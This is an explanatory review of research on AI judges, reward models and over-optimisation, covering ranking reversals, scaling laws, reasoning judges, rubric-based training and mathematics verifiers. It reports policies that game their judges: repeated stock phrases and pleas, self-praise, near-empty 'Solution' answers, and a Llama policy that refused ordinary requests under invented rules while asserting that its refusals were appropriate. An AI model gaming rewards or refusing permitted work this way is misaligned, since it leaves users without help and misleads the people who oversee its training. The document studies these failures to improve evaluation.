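A product often starts giving new kinds of answers because it has been upgraded to a stronger model. If the judge stays the same, it may end up weaker than the model it is judging. Its errors can then reverse a ranking, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove for questions with two possible answers.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. The judge marks A wrong on the 5 questions that A got right and it didn't, but marks A right on the 15 that both got wrong. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is the better model. Real models' answers don't overlap this neatly, but when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the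 ten leading models, their ranking changed substantially.

Adding the mean residual, measured with human labels on a random sample of each model's answers, removes this bias. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels the judge saves when a team combines its scores with the labels in the best possible way. If the team also has an unlimited supply of judge scores, then

labels needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

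Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The table shows the formula's results for the judge used earlier, which has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7.

| Good answers from the product | Agreement with people | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 625 |
| 90% | 88% | 759 |
| 98% | 90% | 929 |

As the product improves, the judge agrees with people more often but saves fewer human labels, because more of the agreement comes from accepting good answers. Most of the information about how products differ comes from the few bad answers, and this judge misses 30% of them.

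Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving can't exceed half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the product gives bad answers. In the second row of the table, for example, 100 of 1,000 answers are bad. The judge catches 70 of them, misses 30 and wrongly rejects 90 good answers, so it makes 120 mistakes, and more than half of the answers it rejects are good. Whenever the mistakes equal or outnumber the bad answers, at least half of the rejected answers must be good, which keeps ρ² at or below one half.

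Their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench mostly showed smaller savings than that. Right-or-wrong verdicts more than halved the number of labels needed only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead saved more labels, but still less than half when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* reports far larger savings, partly because it accepts less precise estimates and partly because it reuses one policy's labels for others. Such reuse may not be safe for a new, stronger model. Fiedler found that sharing one calibration between two models exaggerated the difference between them on engineering questions judged by Mistral Large. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the uncorrected comparison was closer to the truth, but mainly because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel out.

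The limit of one half depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the product's, so it does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the product, the theoretical limit rises from half of the labels to three quarters.

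## Summaries optimised against a learned reward

In most of the cases so far, the answers changed for reasons that had little to do with the judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human raters to measure the effect of training a policy on the judge's own scores.

The researchers, at OpenAI, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Labellers made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which summary people would prefer. The policy started as a model that imitated human-written summaries. Reinforcement learning then raised its reward:

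reward = judge's score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the policy's own summaries. At 3.8 nats, a typical summary is about 45 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model (e^3.8 ≈ 45). A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model.

### Predicted and actual preference

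To see how far they could optimise against one judge, the researchers trained several policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using different values of β. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more. People did prefer them at first, but that preference then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

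Moderate training worked well. The final policies, trained against later reward models, had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

The judge rewarded a heavily optimised policy, which had moved about 250 nats, for summaries that still gave the rough gist of each post but repeated stock phrases. All eight published examples contain "negatively effecting" and end with a plea such as "pls halp", including the summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who simply wanted to learn gymnastics.

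Separate tests of the reward models suggest that the pleas may have come from a bias towards requests for advice. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers were not asking for advice. A reward model of the same size as the exploited one preferred the version with the pointless question about two thirds of the time. It may have been a later version, so linking this bias to the pleas is a guess. But the targeted test found the error easily, and a single agreement figure would not have revealed it.

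The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also favoured longer summaries more than people did. When a labeller's improvement made a summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people. When the improvement made the summary longer, both preferred it 89% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, as this bias would suggest, but people still preferred their summaries after a correction for length.

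### Agreement on the trained policy's summaries

The same study measured how often the larger reward model agreed with labellers on pairs of summaries from a single model. ROUGE, in the last column, is an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary.

| Source of both summaries | Judge and labeller | Two labellers | ROUGE and labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model, imitation only | 70.8% | 68.6% | 57.7% |
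| 6.7B model, imitation only | 69.7% | 70.8% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B policy trained on the judge | 62.3% | 60.4% | 49.9% |

The judge's agreement with labellers fell by about seven points on the trained policy's summaries, but the labellers' agreement with each other also fell, by about ten points (standard error six). Some of the judge's decline therefore probably reflects harder comparisons, and it still agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did. The judge had an advantage, because its training data already included summaries from policies trained against its predecessor.

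These figures could also hide a large overestimate of a policy's quality. If a policy ends every summary with a plea for help and the judge overrates all of them equally, the error cancels when the judge compares two summaries from that policy, so agreement on such pairs could stay high. The comparison with human-written summaries exposes the error because only the policy's summaries contain the plea.

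### A gold judge in place of people

Because measuring a whole curve with human labels is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold judge.

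They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. No training takes place, and the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The other method was reinforcement learning. With d = √KL, the average gold score followed a simple curve in each case:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

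The starting policy scores zero. The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty above). Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d is 2 (4 nats) and returns to zero when d is 4 (16 nats). Whatever the values of α and β, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula.

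Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so teams could optimise against them for longer. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

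Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning required a much larger divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike at the same proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar when people rated summaries from the two methods about equally at the same average reward, although the reinforcement-learning policy had the larger KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats that suits one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

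### Where the gold judge differs from people

One published example shows both over-optimisation and the limits of using a gold judge in place of people. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would surely disagree.

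Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold scores leave out the gap between labels and what people want, and that errors may be correlated between reward models. If the proxy and the gold judge share a mistake, a policy can exploit it and both scores will rise. Actual quality could then start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

Later studies have found the same pattern in other settings, including methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods' results when GPT-4 judged quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

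Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labelled comparisons to the formula, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to do cleanly. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy's average gain in true quality is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

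where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the ceiling. Labels raise it slowly. With p at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40%.

The general form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This supports the square-root and logarithmic shape, but the gold judge is again a model, so a team would still have to run its own comparisons to find where the peak falls with human raters.

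### How optimisation concentrates errors

When a product moves into a new domain, the judge's errors become more or less common depending on what the new answers contain. Optimisation, by contrast, selects answers by the judge's score, so it is more likely to select answers the judge overrates and less likely to select those it underrates.

Random errors alone would only waste some of this effort. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality then rises with the score at a constant rate:

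rate = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of real quality, so quality never falls. A decline requires another kind of error, which the researchers suspect arises when the judge scores answers outside its training data. In a conditional shift, for example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the judge keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

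A simple case shows how quickly selection can concentrate errors. Suppose the judge overrates 5% of a model's answers so badly that it scores them above all the others. If it picks the best of n independent answers, it avoids an overrated one only when none of the n is overrated, so

share of selected answers that are overrated = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

That share is 18.5% for n = 4, 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. The judge and the model that writes the answers are the same in all three cases. An audit of randomly chosen answers would still find an error rate of 5%, even though nearly all the answers users received at n = 64 would be overrated.

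The example assumes that every overrated answer outranks every other answer. Real errors vary in size, and many occur on answers too poor to be selected anyway. A more useful audit would label the selected answers.

### How far an error rate can rise

KL divergence gives a general limit on this effect. Let e be the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge overrates, and d the share after optimisation (no longer the square root used above). Sorting answers into just two groups, overrated and not overrated, discards information, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the two shares is therefore no larger than the policy's:

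d log(d/e) + (1 − d) log((1 − d)/(1 − e)) ≤ KL of the policy

The highest possible d is the value at which the two sides are equal, capped at 100%. For a starting rate of 5%, this limit is about 38% at 0.5 nats, 82% at 2 nats and 100% at 3 nats. The next table compares the limit with the best-of-n example.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Overrated share in the example | Highest share the bound allows |
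|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 18.5% | 43% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 56% | 78% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 96% | 100% |

The bound is a worst case. A policy reaches it only if optimisation changes nothing but how often the policy gives overrated answers. Even best-of-n with a very unfavourable judge stays below the bound, because selection also changes which answers are chosen among the overrated ones and among the rest. Reinforcement learning on real text also changes length, vocabulary and format, which all add to the KL divergence.

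The bound does not rule out any error rate at the distances common in training. The larger of the two final summarisation policies had moved 14 nats from the starting model. At that distance, the bound could exclude a 100% error rate only if the judge overrated fewer than one in a million of the starting model's summaries. In practice, the judge agreed with labellers on the trained policy's summaries about as often as labellers agreed with one another.

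A very small KL limit offers only partial protection. At 0.1 nats, an error rate of 5% can still rise to 17%. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A limit of 0.1 nats also caps any gain in true quality at 0.45 standard deviations, under the formula from Aouad and colleagues.

### A low error rate with high regret

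Regret is the difference in true quality between the policy that training produces and the best policy available. A judge with a low error rate can still produce high regret. For example, a judge might score 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly but give the remaining one, which is useless, the highest score. It would be right 99.9% of the time on a random test set, but a policy that maximises the judge's score, with no limit on how far it can move from its starting point, would give only the useless answer.

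A learned reward function with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) lists several earlier evaluations that distinguish a judge's accuracy on fixed data from the performance of the policy trained against it.

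Test accuracy is still informative. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from size or extra data. Their results weakly supported this. But all their proxies came from one family of models and were trained on labels from the same gold judge, so the relation may not hold between judges with different origins.

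### Reweighting the old comparisons

If over-optimisation occurs because the judge learned from the starting policy's answers, importance weighting might help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as covariate shift, since training changes the policy's answers but not people's preferences between them. They weight each old comparison as follows:

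weight = [P_new(A) / P_old(A)] × [P_new(B) / P_old(B)]

Here A and B are the two answers in a comparison, and P_new and P_old are their probabilities under the current and starting policies. A language model gives these probabilities directly, so the weights are exact, whereas Afrin and Shihab had to estimate theirs from the words in each question.

The method alternates between training the policy on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model on the old comparisons with the new weights. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, after ordinary reinforcement learning and after three rounds of the new method.

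| Task and starting model | Ordinary training | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method did better in every row, though only the first row averages several runs. The policies also improved in a separate experiment where GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. No humans rated any of the results.

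It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Exact weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate the training, so the researchers flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The retrained reward model therefore learned from almost equally weighted comparisons, much like the original. Flattening the weights less, with powers up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement.

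Another test tried parts of the method separately, with one run per version. Ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the reference point for the KL penalty reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not match the full method, so the moving reference point seems useful in itself. The case for reweighting is weaker, because the remaining four points are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs in the main experiment.

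The theory helps explain why the researchers had to flatten the weights. Their bound on the retrained judge's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so larger weights require more data. One of the policies from Stiennon and colleagues was 18 nats from the old policy, which means that a typical answer from the new policy is about 66 million times as likely under that policy as under the old one. A set of 65,000 comparisons between the old policy's answers would probably contain no answer like it.

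Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, which satisfies the formal condition for importance weighting. That guarantees a correct result with unlimited data, but a real dataset contains only the answers that the old policy produced. If none of the labelled summaries ends with "pls halp", reweighting them cannot teach the judge that people dislike the phrase, so someone has to label summaries that contain it.

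## Reasoning judges used as training rewards

A policy can exploit only the mistakes its judge makes, so a judge that makes fewer mistakes might delay or even prevent over-optimisation. Reasoning judges, which are language models that write out an analysis of an answer before scoring it, tend to do better than other judges on fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning judges also train better policies.

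### Small judges that learned from a gold judge

The study follows the design of Gao and colleagues, with a chat model as the gold judge. This model, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, scored answers from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of its scores became training data for smaller judges built from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters because they cost more to run. They learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step known as distillation. A round of reinforcement learning followed:

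reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that was three points off earned a reward of 0.89, and one that gave no usable score earned −1. This round mainly reduced badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty. During training, the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

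The team also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers from the same collection as the judges' training data. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter judge had an alpha of 0.417 without reasoning. Most of the Qwen3 models did better when they reasoned, though the smallest often skipped the reasoning. Fine-tuning removed most of this difference. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge rose to 0.878, between the reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters (0.859) and 8 billion (0.893). These figures give no reason to expect the judges to produce very different policies.

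### Similar agreement, opposite curves

Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but with non-reasoning judges of every size, their gold scores ultimately fell severely. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the decline at any of four strengths. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to prevent a decline, though its policies declined less than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

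Further experiments varied how the judges were built. Some reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning alone, without distillation. One non-reasoning judge received rubrics (lists of criteria for each prompt) written by the gold judge. Other judges were trained on reasoning with fewer tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
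|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 0.860 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 0.799 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 0.860 | Better than with 43 tokens, lower than with 982 |
| 4B, distilled, full reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |
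| 8B, distilled, about 982 tokens | 0.893 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced policies whose gold scores fell. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than 0.01 in agreement, yet only the distilled one produced policies with high gold scores, so reasoning alone was not enough. Untuned Qwen3 4B, used as a reasoning judge, also brought little improvement.

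The same split appeared with judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one, although here the reasoning judge did score higher on the test. After fine-tuning, it matched the gold judge's choice 94.8% of the time and the non-reasoning judge did so 90.0% of the time, so reasoning cut errors by almost half. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 85.0% and 79.8%. Training took about six times as long as with single scores because the judge had to compare every sampled answer with the others, and the team tried only one policy.

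### High scores for useless answers

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented rules that prohibited them, and added text asserting that its refusals were appropriate. The gold judge's instructions already called for very low scores for answers written to manipulate the judge. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it. They report no formal human rating of these answers, but refusing an ordinary request under an invented rule plainly does not help the user.

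The rising gold score was therefore over-optimisation too. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges exploited flaws that the gold judge did not share, so their gold scores fell. At least one policy trained against a distilled judge exploited a flaw that the gold judge also had, so its gold score rose. Distillation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, which would explain why judges that were not trained on its reasoning did not lead to the same result.

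Liu and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical to its effectiveness. Both explanations may be partly right. The gold scores rose for hundreds of steps before the sudden jump, and some of that early rise could be real improvement. Only human ratings of answers from that period could show whether it was.

### When the second judge has the same weakness

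The same Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. On creative writing, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 and well ahead of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (36.4%). On hard technical prompts, it beat o3-mini 39.1% of the time. A policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its answers also contained text aimed at the judge. The policies based on Qwen models did not do as well.

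The high Arena-Hard scores are weak evidence of quality because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, had the same weakness. Arena-Hard would normally provide an independent check, since it uses different prompts, a different judging format and a different judge. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. Their experiment therefore does not show whether a judge from another company would have rejected the answers.

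Choosing another company offers only limited protection. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as k judges whose errors have an average correlation r:

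equivalent independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number above 1/r, which is about 2.6 for this panel.

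The same correlations show how often a second judge would repeat the first one's mistakes. If each judge is wrong on a share e of answers, then

share of the first judge's mistakes that the second repeats = e + r × (1 − e)

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of answers. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat 10% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.21 it would repeat 29%, and with 0.391 it would repeat 45%. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

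All these figures describe varied answers that nobody had optimised against a judge. After training, the policy may repeat a single strategy in every answer the second judge grades. The judge's 250 verdicts on creative writing would then be closer to one test of that strategy than to 250 separate tests, because a strategy that fools the judge once will probably fool it almost every time.

### What agreement can predict

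The 738 test answers came from a range of other models, and probably none of them contained an invented rule followed by praise for obeying it. Agreement also measures something different from what training uses. In the algorithm that Liu and colleagues used, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's influence on training depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

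If a judge overrates all eight answers by two points, its agreement with the gold judge falls, but the advantages stay the same. But if it agrees with the gold judge on seven answers and badly overrates the eighth, training pushes the policy towards the eighth.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how a judge's agreement with reference labels relates to the results of training against it. The judges applied rubrics to medical, legal and financial answers, and the reference labels came from three frontier models. The researchers measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, and trained Qwen3 policies with some of the judges. On difficult medical prompts, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B an F1 of 0.76, but the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them both scored 0.34. Qwen3 8B also had an F1 of about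 0.76, but when it judged a policy of the same model, that policy ended up worse than before training.

Very low agreement was still a useful warning. The judge LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54 and produced weak policies, including a small one that ended well below its starting score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that high benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to work well in reinforcement learning, and that accuracy better predicts performance in best-of-n sampling.

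Plesner and colleagues emphasise the savings. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per thousand graded tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 under the more careful procedure they used for final scores. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with Gemma scored within one point of the best on average. But they chose Gemma after seeing the results and did not repeat runs in a controlled way. They also did not test specifically whether policies exploited judge errors, so a policy that fooled all three reference models would have counted as a success.

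### The case for stronger judges

Several results favour stronger judges, though none solves the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that on school arithmetic, a Qwen 2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted nearly all wrong answers late in training, while one with 7 billion accepted about half.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed the difference through training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each prompt had a rubric, the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. The training judge was either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers. Of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked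 as met since the previous check, the last two columns of the table show the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medical, science) | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

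Here the agreement test did identify the better judge, and a separate medical benchmark supports the same ranking. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many.

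Nothing in these results resembles the false refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b in the study by Liu and colleagues. The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and a refusal includes little of it. But this emphasis created a different problem. The panel of three models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

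Judges can therefore share a weakness because of their instructions as well as their training. Three excellent models applying the same incomplete rubric will all miss what it leaves out. A stronger training judge still helped. On the medical prompts, it more than halved the loss of overall quality that the panel found when judging without rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they calculate how probable those answers would be for the same policy without the rubric. This probability rises as training makes the policy write as if it could always see the rubric. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, that score uses the rubric, so the signal would not reveal what the rubric leaves out.

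### Falling scores and rising scores

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of check every 20 training steps, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

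The researchers argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one judge's score fall while the other's rises. They are right, so a falling second score is a useful warning, though they acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change along with the policy. A rising second score is much weaker evidence that a policy is improving, since the gold judge's score also rose in the study by Liu and colleagues.

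Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a policy extra reward for praising its own answers. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard it scored higher than the other policy, 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favors self-praise.

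As a remedy, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. For their largest policy, this raised the score the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 2 points on medical prompts and 7 on science prompts. The science score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

A modest gain can also look smaller under a different judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), training raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 according to the training judge, but only from 0.772 to 0.795 according to GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini scored new answers to 81 prompts, so chance may account for some of the difference.

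In the studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, models supplied the reference scores throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts and found agreement within the range that experts reach with one another on similar benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such agreement on ordinary answers holds once a policy has adapted to its judge.

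*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a human reader compare answers to 100 science questions without knowing which model wrote them. The reader preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained model 6 times, with 22 ties or unsure verdicts. In the 72 cases where the reader and GPT-4o's rubric scores each favoured one answer, both favoured the same answer 69 times. Rubric rewards can therefore produce gains that people recognise. However, the untrained model was a base model, which is easy to beat, and the comparison covered only one finished policy, so it does not show how agreement changed during training. Even so, far fewer than 100 such comparisons would have exposed the Llama policy's false refusals.

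## Mathematics judges and the first flaw a policy exploits

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can often check a solution, so researchers can count the wrong answers that a judge rewards during training. Developers still use AI judges for such problems because these programs reject some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for example by treating 45° and π/4 as different angles. An AI judge that sees the reference answer can recognise that the two are equal, but it may also accept text that contains no answer at all.

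The records of a training run can't reveal such mistakes. If a judge accepts 1,000 answers, the rewards, policy updates and logs are the same whether all of the answers are correct or only 600 are. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no monitor can distinguish two such cases using only the prompts, answers and verdicts. Labels showing which answers are correct have to come from people or from a checking program that plays no part in the reward.

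### Judges that accept a lone bracket

Zhao, Liu and colleagues found the problem when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, typically openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten such answers, including a blank space and a colon, for questions from five reasoning datasets. None of these answers solves anything, so the share a judge accepts is its false-positive rate on them. The table compares this rate with each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers.

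| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did, yet it accepted about five times as many empty answers. The 500 ordinary answers came from a model's real attempts at the questions, so they could hardly have exposed this flaw. The researchers built the last judge in the table themselves, and added 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, all labelled as wrong, to its training data. This nearly eliminated the flaw without reducing agreement with people.

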